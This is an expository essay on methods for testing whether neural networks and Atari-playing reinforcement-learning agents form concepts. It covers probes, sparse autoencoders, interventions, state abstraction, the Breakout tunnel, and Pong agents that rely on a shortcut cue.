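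The best-known lesson in using probes comes from a network trained on the board game Othello, though not by reinforcement learning. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict a legal next move from a list of the squares played so far, in order. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

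To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network, so training the network seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. These probes were unlikely to be working out the board themselves, because their error on the untrained network was still about 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, though not in a simple linear form.

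Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" (the disc belongs to the player about to move) and "yours" (it belongs to the opponent). The probes' accuracy rose from at most 75% to 99.6%.

The first labels failed because of the choice of labels, not because of the network. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither of these is true. As with "exclusive or", no single weighted sum of the two facts can compute this. The rules also give the network little reason to make colour easy to read, since, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, working out the legal moves requires only knowing whose disc is whose.

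*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison and finds that disc placement alone explains the 75% linear score for black and white. The probe for "mine" and "theirs", however, closed 92% of the gap between the strictest baseline and a perfect score.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a distinction is absent. A probe also needs labels, which researchers can supply only for distinctions they already have. Nanda and colleagues had to think of "mine" before they could find it, and no probe of this kind would have found a distinction that the network used but nobody could think of.

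### Looking for features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is meant to get round this problem. It is a second, smaller network that takes the first network's activity $x$ and learns to rebuild it from a long list of directions, each of which is a fixed pattern of activity:

$$\hat x=z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots+z_md_m$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is how strongly it is present. Training minimises

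$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The idea is that networks may store more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction, which would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers look at the inputs on which a direction is strongly present and try to work out what they have in common. In a game-playing agent, a direction present on a strange but consistent set of positions would be a good candidate for a concept nobody had thought to probe for.

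Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, so they could miss unfamiliar concepts that are rarely active.

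They also trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. At picking out known concepts such as sentiment, they scored 0.69 against 0.72.

These baselines were only partly random, however. In the most successful one, training could turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start and could freely adjust the part that detects when a direction is present. With the directions completely fixed, the share of variation that one design explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues seem right to present their result as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

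Two studies raised related doubts in 2025. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features even from language models with random weights, and Paulo and Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six standard scores and found that two could get worse as an autoencoder trained. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose internal units they knew by design. The autoencoder's directions matched the true ones with an average score of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, scored 0.709.

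A feature from a sparse autoencoder is best treated as a lead to investigate. It becomes more credible if it reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, and if it outperforms random directions on their next test.

### Does the network use it?

A network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes are designed to show what a network encodes, not how the network uses that information, and may wrongly suggest that its model of the world is sound. To test for use, researchers change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes as expected if it used the supposed concept.

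Nanda and colleagues did this with the directions that their probes had found. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, they added the direction for "mine" on that square:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,d_{\text{mine}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The list of moves fed to the network stayed the same. If the network used this direction to represent the disc, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the unaltered network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors when judged by the altered board. After the push, the average was 0.10. Li and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even on boards that no legal game could produce. Memorised games can hardly explain that.

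The equivalent in Breakout would be to shift the represented position of the ball to the left and check that the estimated value of moving left goes up. Adding a random direction with the same strength should not have this effect. Without that control, the change in behaviour might only show that a strong enough intervention disrupts the network.

An intervention can succeed and still mislead researchers about which direction matters. Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit facts in a language model so that it would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and autoencoders with nearly random directions did just as well, reaching 0.78 in one setting. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some combination will usually change the activity as intended, whether or not any single direction corresponds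 to something in the network.

An intervention also shows only that a representation can affect behaviour, and the network may reach the same answer in other ways. From about mid-game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough once the board is nearly full. Yet pushing the "mine" direction still worked in these late positions. If researchers had instead removed the board representation and seen no change, they might have wrongly concluded that the network never used it.

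### Does it hold in changed situations?

Someone who can think that a car is red and that a house is blue should also be able to think that the house is red. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that to have a concept, a thinker must be able to combine it freely with their other concepts. He called this the generality constraint. The natural test for an agent is a combination it has not met in training.

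*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test on a simple reinforcement-learning agent. In each round, the agent received one of 27 objects, identified only by a number. It chose one of six experiments, predicted the outcome, and earned a reward if it was right. Every object had a mass, a charge and a size, each with three possible values, but the agent's input included none of them. Each property determined the outcome of two experiments. Mass, for example, determined how far an object stretched a spring and how it moved when struck.

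The agent had nine internal labels with no preset meaning, which linked the 27 objects to the 18 possible predictions. To make a prediction, it moved at random from the object to a label and from the label to a prediction, favouring the stronger connections. A reward strengthened the two connections the agent had just used.

Ried and colleagues say this agent possesses an abstract concept if it has a set of labels that is exhaustive and exclusive, meaning that every object connects strongly to exactly one label in the set. The set represents a variable, such as mass, and each label represents a value, such as "heavy". They analyzed 20 trained agents and found an average of 3.00 variables with 3.03 values each, matching the world they had built.

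They also withheld feedback on one pairing of object and experiment throughout training, and the agents still predicted its outcome correctly 69% of the time. Agents without the middle layer learned the other pairings far faster, but they could only guess on the one without feedback and were right a third of the time.

The definition is attractive because it identifies a concept by its structure, so it could pick out a variable that nobody had named. In this experiment, though, the researchers themselves had hidden mass, charge and size in the world, and they gave the agent exactly nine labels for the nine values. That comes close to what Turing called cheating. The definition also doesn't carry over directly to DQN, where hundreds of numbers are active at once and no single label links the screen to the action.

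A network can perform well without the concepts people would expect it to have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it learned to do almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance by Newton's law of gravitation. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

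Vafa and colleagues' more general test, the inductive-bias probe, looks at how a trained network extrapolates from a little new data. In Othello, they assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network briefly on some games with these labels, and record what it predicts for other games. Then they repeat this with new random labels. If the network thinks in terms of boards, so to speak, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, while lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the board that a list of moves $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ for the network's prediction, the two measures are

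$$\text{R-IB}=P\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=P\big[\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

The published scores put both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Five types of network learned to choose legal Othello moves about 90% of the time or more, but on D-IB all five scored lower than untrained networks of the same type. The transformer, the type used for Othello-GPT, scored 0.624 trained and 0.843 untrained. The trained networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same legal moves.

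This is compatible with what Nanda and colleagues found. Othello-GPT can represent every square and use the squares to choose moves, even if something else governs how such a network extends what it learns to a new task. Random labels for whole boards are also an odd test for a network that represents the board square by square. But the measures seem to capture something practical, because networks that scored better also more easily learned ordinary facts about the board, such as which colour had more discs. A poor score rules out only the structure that the researchers thought to test, and it took a separate analysis to suggest that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves.

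Researchers can test an Atari agent by altering the game, and such tests have exposed agents that follow the wrong cue. But an agent may pass because the change was too small to matter, or it may still represent the ball correctly on the altered screen and fail only because it never learned what to do next.

### Is it missing from the designers' stock of concepts?

To tell whether an agent has formed a new concept, researchers need a list of the concepts people already had, preferably written before anyone looks inside the network. For Breakout, the list would include the terms in the code, the words in the manual, and the terms experienced players use with each other. It should also include simple combinations of these, such as "ball to the left of the paddle", which would hardly count as new concepts.

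It also helps to know which distinctions the task itself rewards, and researchers can work this out without consulting anyone's vocabulary. The tool for this is state abstraction, which means treating different situations as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the many versions of the idea together. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.) One version merges two states when every action has the same optimal value in both:

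$$\phi(s)=\phi(s')\quad\text{exactly when}\quad Q^*(s,a)=Q^*(s',a)\ \text{for every action } a$$

A very small catching game shows what this does. There are five columns, with a ball in one and a paddle in one, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 states. The agent makes a single move, left, stay or right, and a wall blocks any move off the edge. The reward is 1 if the paddle ends up under the ball and 0 otherwise. Since there is only one move, the value of each action is just the reward it brings. The 25 states fall into six classes:

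| Values of left, stay, right | States | What the states have in common |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | The ball is one column to the left of the paddle |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | The ball is one column to the right |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | The paddle is under the ball, away from the walls |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | The paddle is under the ball at the left wall |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | The paddle is under the ball at the right wall |
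| (0, 0, 0) | 12 | The ball is out of reach |

Neither object's position survives by itself. Someone who knew only that a state belonged to the class (1, 0, 0) could not say where the ball was, because it might be in any of the first four columns. What mostly survives is the relation between ball and paddle. (The two classes with a single state do give away both positions, but only because of the walls.)

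These classes differ from the way most players would describe the game. A player would have little reason to distinguish a catch at the wall from a catch in the middle, but their values differ because both "left" and "stay" succeed at the left wall. A player would surely distinguish a ball far to the left from one far to the right, but both fall in the same class because no move can reach either.

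A small change to the rules, such as giving the paddle two moves before the ball lands, changes the classes. From the middle column, the paddle can then reach a ball at either edge, but only if it first moves toward the ball. The two positions that used to be "out of reach" now have different action values, so an agent would have to tell them apart.

The classes also depend on what the learner has to preserve. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five criteria from the earlier work. If the learner must preserve only a best action and its value, the one-move game needs four classes: go left, stay, go right, and out of reach. If it must preserve only a best action, the game needs three, since any move will do when the ball is out of reach. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy when the merged states have equal action values, but it can end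 up with a bad policy when they share only a best action.

DQN learns action values, so the relevant comparison is the six-class version, which has the fewest distinctions a network needs to get every value right. A real network may draw many more, since nothing in the training forces it to merge states with equal values. Researchers would still have to use probes and interventions to find out which distinctions it draws.

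An inventory can make an old idea look new because the researchers left something out or did not know the game well. Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that Othello-GPT also represents which discs have just changed colour. Their surprise was about the network, since any Othello player is familiar with flipped discs. Researchers can also mistake a new idea for an old one, because once someone has explained a distinction clearly, it is easy to believe that people always had it.

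### Can it be put briefly in existing words?

A distinction can lack its own word and still be easy to explain, as with "Schadenfreude" in English. Each class in the catching game can be described in a few words, and the Othello distinction can be described in one, "mine".

One way to measure this is to have one person write a short description of a feature and another use it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used language models for both jobs. The first model saw up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description. The second used the description to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. For one autoencoder design, the second model was right 90% of the time. But it was also right 88% of the time for the version with nearly random directions, whose features got descriptions such as "words expressing kindness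 and positive traits of individuals". A short description that predicts activations well therefore doesn't prove that the network has the concept.

A low score also doesn't show that a feature is beyond human vocabulary, since no short description fits noise either. The interesting case would be a feature that passed the tests for use and for changed situations but that no short description fit. Researchers could then allow longer and longer descriptions and see how quickly the predictions improved. They would need a capable describer, because a poor one will make ordinary features seem hard to describe.

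The length of a description also depends on the speaker's vocabulary. A chess player can say "fork" where a beginner would need a sentence about one piece attacking two others. So a long description may mean only that nobody has needed a word for the distinction yet.

### Can another learner acquire it and do better?

If a distinction is real and useful, it should be worth something outside the network in which researchers found it. Walsh and colleagues measure this for artificial learners by comparing the average time needed to solve a new task from scratch with the time needed when the learner receives an abstraction from earlier tasks:

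$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{\text{average time without the abstraction}}{\text{average time with it}}$$

In one example, each state of a small grid world consists of two coordinates, a colour, and a counter. Merging states with equal action values showed that the counter was irrelevant, so a learner in a new version of the world could ignore it and had far fewer states to consider. An abstraction that preserved only the best action discarded everything except one coordinate. This made the new task smaller still, but planning with that abstraction produced a policy that was no longer optimal.

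An abstraction can also fail to transfer because the original task was too easy. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3 by 3 grid where the agent earns a reward by entering the right-hand column. Always moving right is optimal, so an agent that only needs to maximise reward can treat all nine squares as the same. This abstraction is useless in a second task that rewards a different column, because the agent has to know whether to go left or right. An abstraction that predicts the whole sequence of future rewards distinguishes the three columns and works in both tasks.

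The other learner may also be a person, as when researchers tried to teach grandmasters chess ideas from AlphaZero. Such a study needs a control group that spends the same time on ordinary positions, because people improve with practice whatever they study. The test positions should be new and include some where the idea does not apply. Otherwise, a pupil who had only memorised a type of move would look the same as one who understood when to play it.

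If the pupils pass, they have learned a new distinction that helped them. If they fail, the distinction may be worthless, the teaching may have been poor, or the idea may be too hard for people, as adult ideas are for Nagel's imaginary nine-year-olds. A second network could help decide between these explanations. If it learned faster with the distinction than with a random one of the same size, the distinction would be useful even though people did not learn it.

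## The tunnel in Breakout and the map of Space Invaders

The tunnel that DQN digs in Breakout is probably the best-known case of an Atari agent seeming to have an idea. The agent keeps sending the ball to one side of the brick wall until it opens a gap. The ball then flies through the gap and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, knocking out bricks from behind while the agent has almost nothing to do. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, showed this at a technology conference in 2014. Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*, a 2015 column by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, describes the demonstration, which the assembled experts applauded. After an hour of training the agent often returned the ball, after two it played better than most people, and after four it was tunnelling.

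Koch calls the strategy innovative and very clever, and Mnih and colleagues call it optimal. Hassabis more soberly told the audience that the program exploits a weakness it has found in the game, and added, "This is all automatic." Everyone who watched saw a tunnel, but that doesn't show whether anything in the network corresponds to one.

### How reward alone could produce the tunnel

During training every brick counts as one point, so what matters to DQN is how soon the points arrive. Suppose an agent earned a point every $N$ choices without end. With a discount of $\gamma$, this would be worth

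$$\gamma^{N}+\gamma^{2N}+\gamma^{3N}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma^{N}}$$

At DQN's discount of 0.99, hitting a brick every 20 choices is worth about 4.5, and hitting one every 4 choices is worth about 24.4. These rates are made up, but they show why a ball trapped behind the wall is so valuable. It hits bricks in quick succession, and the agent is unlikely to lose it.

Q-learning then spreads this value to earlier situations. Screens with the ball behind the wall gain value first, then screens with the ball heading into the gap, then screens with the ball heading for a column that has one brick left. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will end up digging a tunnel, although it never compares that plan with others.

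Mnih and colleagues recorded DQN's value estimate during one such game. It was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the breakthrough, and passed 23 once the ball was through. So the network distinguishes a nearly finished tunnel from an ordinary position before the extra points arrive. But it could do this with separate learned responses, each tied to a particular arrangement of pixels on one side of the screen. To have a concept of a tunnel, it would have to treat gaps in different places as the same kind of thing.

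An even simpler habit might be enough to produce a tunnel. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained agents with an extra layer that gives each part of the image a weight, to show which parts count most. In one of their Breakout agents, the weight moved to the top of the screen after the agent had destroyed several bricks there, and stayed there when the ball went elsewhere. They speculate that this agent has no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". The tunnel would then deepen because every return to the same column removes the next brick.

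In a second design, the weight moved to the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, which looks more like recognising a tunnel. This agent played worse, with an average score of 532 against 624. Nikulin and colleagues offer both readings as interpretations of images, and observing the agents' play would not help decide between them, because both agents dig tunnels.

### The map of Space Invaders

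In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of descending aliens and shelters behind orange bunkers. Mnih and colleagues used this game to study how DQN represents what it sees. They let the trained agent play for two hours and saved the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer for each screen. They then used those numbers to plot each screen as a dot on a flat map, coloured by the value DQN estimated for it.

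They drew the map with t-SNE, a method for showing data with many dimensions in two. It starts by giving each pair of screens a similarity $p_{ij}$, which is large only if their lists of 512 numbers are close. It then places the screens on the page at positions $y_i$ and works out how similar they look there:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

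Finally, it moves the dots around to make the mismatch $\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as possible. The penalty is heavy when two screens with similar network activity end up far apart on the page, and much lighter when screens with dissimilar activity are misplaced. Neighbouring dots therefore usually represent similar activity in the network, but the distance between two remote groups means very little.

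Screens that look alike mostly landed close together, but so did some that look different, when DQN gave them similar values. For instance, screens from near the end of a level were neighbours even when their bunkers differed. Mnih and colleagues explain that the bunkers matter little by then. The network seems to have mostly discarded a difference that a person would notice at once.

Part of this follows from how DQN works, since screens that produce nearly the same activity in the network must get nearly the same values. But the network can also give two screens the same value while representing them quite differently. For example, DQN gave high values both to full screens and to nearly empty ones, since clearing the last aliens brings on a new screen full of targets, yet examples of the two appear at opposite corners of the map.

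Mnih and colleagues also fed the network screens from half an hour of human play. Many of the dots for these screens overlapped with those from the agent's own games, so the arrangement is not limited to situations the agent brought about itself.

### A concept space organised by value

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, discussed the map on the forum LessWrong soon after it appeared. He was interested in what happens to a learner's values when it acquires new concepts. In his view, concepts are tools for getting rewards. Suppose that an action in situation $s_1$ brings a reward, and that from each of the situations $s_2$ to $s_5$ a single action leads to $s_1$. A learner should then form a common concept covering $s_2$ to $s_5$, more similar to its concept of $s_1$ than to its concept of a situation many steps away.

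Sotala thought the map showed that the agent had learned "a primitive concept space", in which the relations between concepts depend on their value and on how easily the agent can move from one game state to another. He added that human concepts do not come only from rewards, since people also seem to build models of their surroundings without being rewarded for it.

One commenter doubted that the agent had learned anything like a human player's concepts, such as ship, shield, bullet, invader or group of invaders. The commenter said people would quickly adapt if the ship had to shoot from the top of the screen to the bottom, and asked what the agent would predict next if it were shown a film of the ship flying up into the invaders. Another commenter replied that the agent's concepts were bound to be alien, because its world consists of coordinates and patterns of movement, and the picture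 on the screen is only there for people. This commenter was willing to bet that researchers could find the player's position, the enemies' height and something like the aim of a shot in the network, if it was deep and wide enough.

The question about the film can be partly answered. A third commenter said that DQN has an internal simulator, but Mnih and colleagues describe the method as model-free, meaning that it never explicitly estimates what will happen next. DQN outputs only estimates of future points, so it has no output that could predict the collision.

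Sotala's reading fits the map, but the map is weak evidence for it. Successive screens look almost the same, so they would probably lie close together on a map of an untrained network too. Each dot on the flat map also stands for a whole screen, so the map has no obvious way to show "ship", which is a part that nearly all screens share. The map therefore can't confirm the first commenter's doubts either.

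### Looking for the ship and the ball

Probes can settle the bet in the comments, and *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) supplied the labels for doing so. Anand and colleagues studied annotated versions of the code of 22 games to find out which byte of the console's memory holds what. They labelled seven quantities for Space Invaders and 35 for Breakout, including the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates and the state of the bricks.

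Most of their work concerns networks that learn without any reward, but they also made what they call a first attempt at examining reward-trained agents. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and then trained linear probes to read each labelled quantity from the agents' internal activity. They measured success with the F1 score, which takes account of both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect probe. The middle columns here compare the reward-trained agent with the same network at its random starting weights:

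| Game | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | PPO agent | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Space Invaders | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Average of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Training on reward had made the game's own quantities harder to read. Probes scored lower on the PPO agent than on the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, and higher only in Tennis. In Pong, they scored just 0.09, although PPO agents with this amount of training reached the game's maximum score of 21. The last column shows that a network of this type can carry the information when it is trained to do so.

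This appears to support the commenter who doubted that the agent had a concept of the ship, but the probes had to predict the exact value of a byte, one of up to 256. An agent that only registered how far the ball was to the left or right of the paddle could play well and still fail this test. Similarly, linear probes did poorly on Othello-GPT until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. If only the relation between ball and paddle matters for reward, training does not favor keeping the ball's absolute position, which an untrained network has not learned to discard. Anand and colleagues did not probe for such relations. They call the results preliminary and say that other agents need testing.

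Their reward-free method, which trains a network to tell whether two frames are consecutive, did far better, with probe scores of 0.66 on Breakout and 0.41 on Space Invaders. That fits Sotala's caveat about human concepts. If people learn "ball" and "ship" largely from watching how things move, an agent that learns only from points may never need those concepts in the same form.

### Looking for the tunnel inside the network

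Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, applied the mapping method to DQN itself, playing Breakout. They recorded 120,000 game states and coloured the map by hand-coded features, such as the ball's position and direction and the number of missing bricks. One feature detected a tunnel, which they approximated as at least one column without bricks.

The map divided into groups that resemble sub-tasks. In three neighbouring clusters, the agent was carving a tunnel on the left. These clusters differed in whether the ball was heading for the gap, bouncing back from it, or on the right of the screen. Once the agent entered them, it stayed until it finished the tunnel, and the estimated value rose as the bricks in the way disappeared. The agent then passed through a single point on the map into another set of clusters, separated by whether the ball was above or below the bricks.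 An automatic clustering method found most of the same structure without the hand-coded features.

Zahavy and colleagues conclude that DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. That conclusion seems too strong. Screens from the digging phase follow each other in time, show similar walls and have similar values, and any of these could explain why they are grouped together. The agent dug on the left, so the map doesn't show whether the network would have put a tunnel on the right in the same group.

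A more interesting small cluster comes from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball slip through a tunnel the agent has not finished carving. The values of these positions were as high as those after a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation follows the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels. It also suggests that the agent assigns high value to having the ball behind the wall, however it got there, while "tunnel" is the human viewer's explanation of how it usually gets there.

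Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, looked for the tunnel with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They used A3C agents, which have both an actor and a critic. To measure how much a spot $(i,j)$ matters, they blurred the current frame around it and computed

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I)-u(I'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

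where $u$ is the actor's list of scores for the possible actions, $I$ is the original sequence of frames and $I'_{ij}$ is the sequence with the blur. They did the same with the critic's value estimate.

In Breakout, the agent seemed to switch into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected likely places for a tunnel to matter from early in the game. In their example, the far left of the wall had little effect on the critic at first. Twenty frames later it had a strong effect, which lasted for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, a particular alien became important to the actor before the agent shot at it, and then to the critic when the shot was about to score. Greydanus and colleagues call this aiming. Half-trained agents seemed to fire upward at nothing in particular.

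To check the method, the researchers trained some agents on screens with added pixels that revealed an expert's next move. The saliency maps picked out these pixels. So the maps can show where useful information is, but not what the network represents there. The left of the wall could affect the critic's output because a tunnel is under way there, or just because a brick is missing.

### Moving the tunnel

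Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues single out a remark by Zahavy and colleagues about Seaquest, a submarine game, in which the agent supposedly noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

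They derived a testable prediction from the tunnel explanation. If the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it, a tunnel somewhere else should be just as salient. They trained an agent with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and used a rewritten version of Breakout that let them move objects directly. They shifted the bricks sideways, mirrored them, and mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency did not move with the tunnel. It became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right, and even the complete mirror image did not reproduce the original pattern.

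This is the best evidence that "tunnel" is the viewers' concept, not the agent's. The result also fits the network's design, which the A2C agent shares with DQN. The layer after the convolutional layers has separate weights for each position, so what the network learns about a gap on one side may not carry over to the other.

Still, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency here, not whether the agent sent the ball into the moved tunnel. Their work on Amidar, a maze game, shows that saliency and play don't always change together. The displayed score in Amidar was often as salient as the player's figure. They replaced it with random numbers, reset it at intervals, held it fixed or made it count down. The agent's results suffered to different degrees, yet the saliency maps hardly changed. A changed saliency map in Breakout might therefore not mean that the agent played differently. Counting how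 often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have tested this more directly.

### Changing the layout

Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, an AI company, did measure play. For *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) they trained A3C agents on their own version of Breakout and then changed the layout without further training. They compared these agents with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans with them. It receives the objects ready-made, so they gave some of the A3C agents extra input marking the objects as well. These are the average scores:

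| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A person who could play Breakout would barely notice the higher paddle. A3C did poorly even with the objects marked, so it had difficulties beyond picking out the ball and paddle.

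The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the size of the drop is unknown, and they trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, whereas DQN had 50 million. Vicarious' company post *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) partly makes up for the missing score with results from Space Invaders. A3C scored 44.2 out of a possible 50 on the original game, 34.5 when the bunkers were 3% higher, and 6.94 with only one alien, where random play scored 7.45.

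This result comes close to answering the first commenter on Sotala's post. An agent with a usable concept of an invader should be able to deal with a single invader, but this agent did no better than chance. Vicarious's post concludes that deep reinforcement learning "wins the game but misses the point". Vicarious was promoting a rival method, but the test results don't depend on that conclusion. Researchers have since modified many more Atari games using a tool called HackAtari.

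### Which of the six questions the case answers

The tunnel is clearly not a new concept. People already had a word for it, and Zahavy and colleagues could write a rough detector for it, so even a perfect representation of the tunnel would not have taken DQN beyond the vocabulary of Breakout players. The cluster caused by the emulator bug is a better candidate for a new concept because nobody had planned for it, but it can also be described in a sentence.

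The evidence is mixed on whether the distinctions are present. DQN's last layer separates the phases of a Breakout game, but the positions of single objects were hard to read from PPO agents. The evidence on changed situations is mostly negative, though it comes from A2C and A3C agents, not DQN.

The maps cannot show whether an agent uses the groups on them to choose its actions, because the researchers who drew the maps recorded the network's activity without altering it. Greydanus and colleagues did weaken their agents' memory signal by 1%, and in Breakout this affected the choice of action most just before the ball reached the paddle. But they weakened the whole signal at once, so the result doesn't show whether any particular distinction mattered. None of these researchers tested whether a new learner would improve if given the groups on the maps.

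## Atari agents that follow the wrong cue

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it gives the opponent a point. The agent controls the right paddle, the game controls the left, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. An agent that regularly scores close to 20 would seem to need some grasp of where the ball is.

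*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that an agent playing Pong may follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game moves that paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle follows the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by following the opponent's. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what people take the task to be about.

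### Hiding and freezing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels. Functions written by people turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree's moves depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide.

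The researchers also trained ordinary PPO agents on pixels. These agents averaged 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human reference player. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. However, when the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in the game, both the PPO agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. DQN agents had a similar drop.

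The weakness of this test is that a screen with a missing paddle is unlike anything in training, so it might disrupt the network whatever cue the network uses. Freezing the opponent is a better test because every object stays on the screen. The opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball and starts again only after the agent hits the ball. While the ball travels toward the agent, the opponent's paddle no longer shows the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15.

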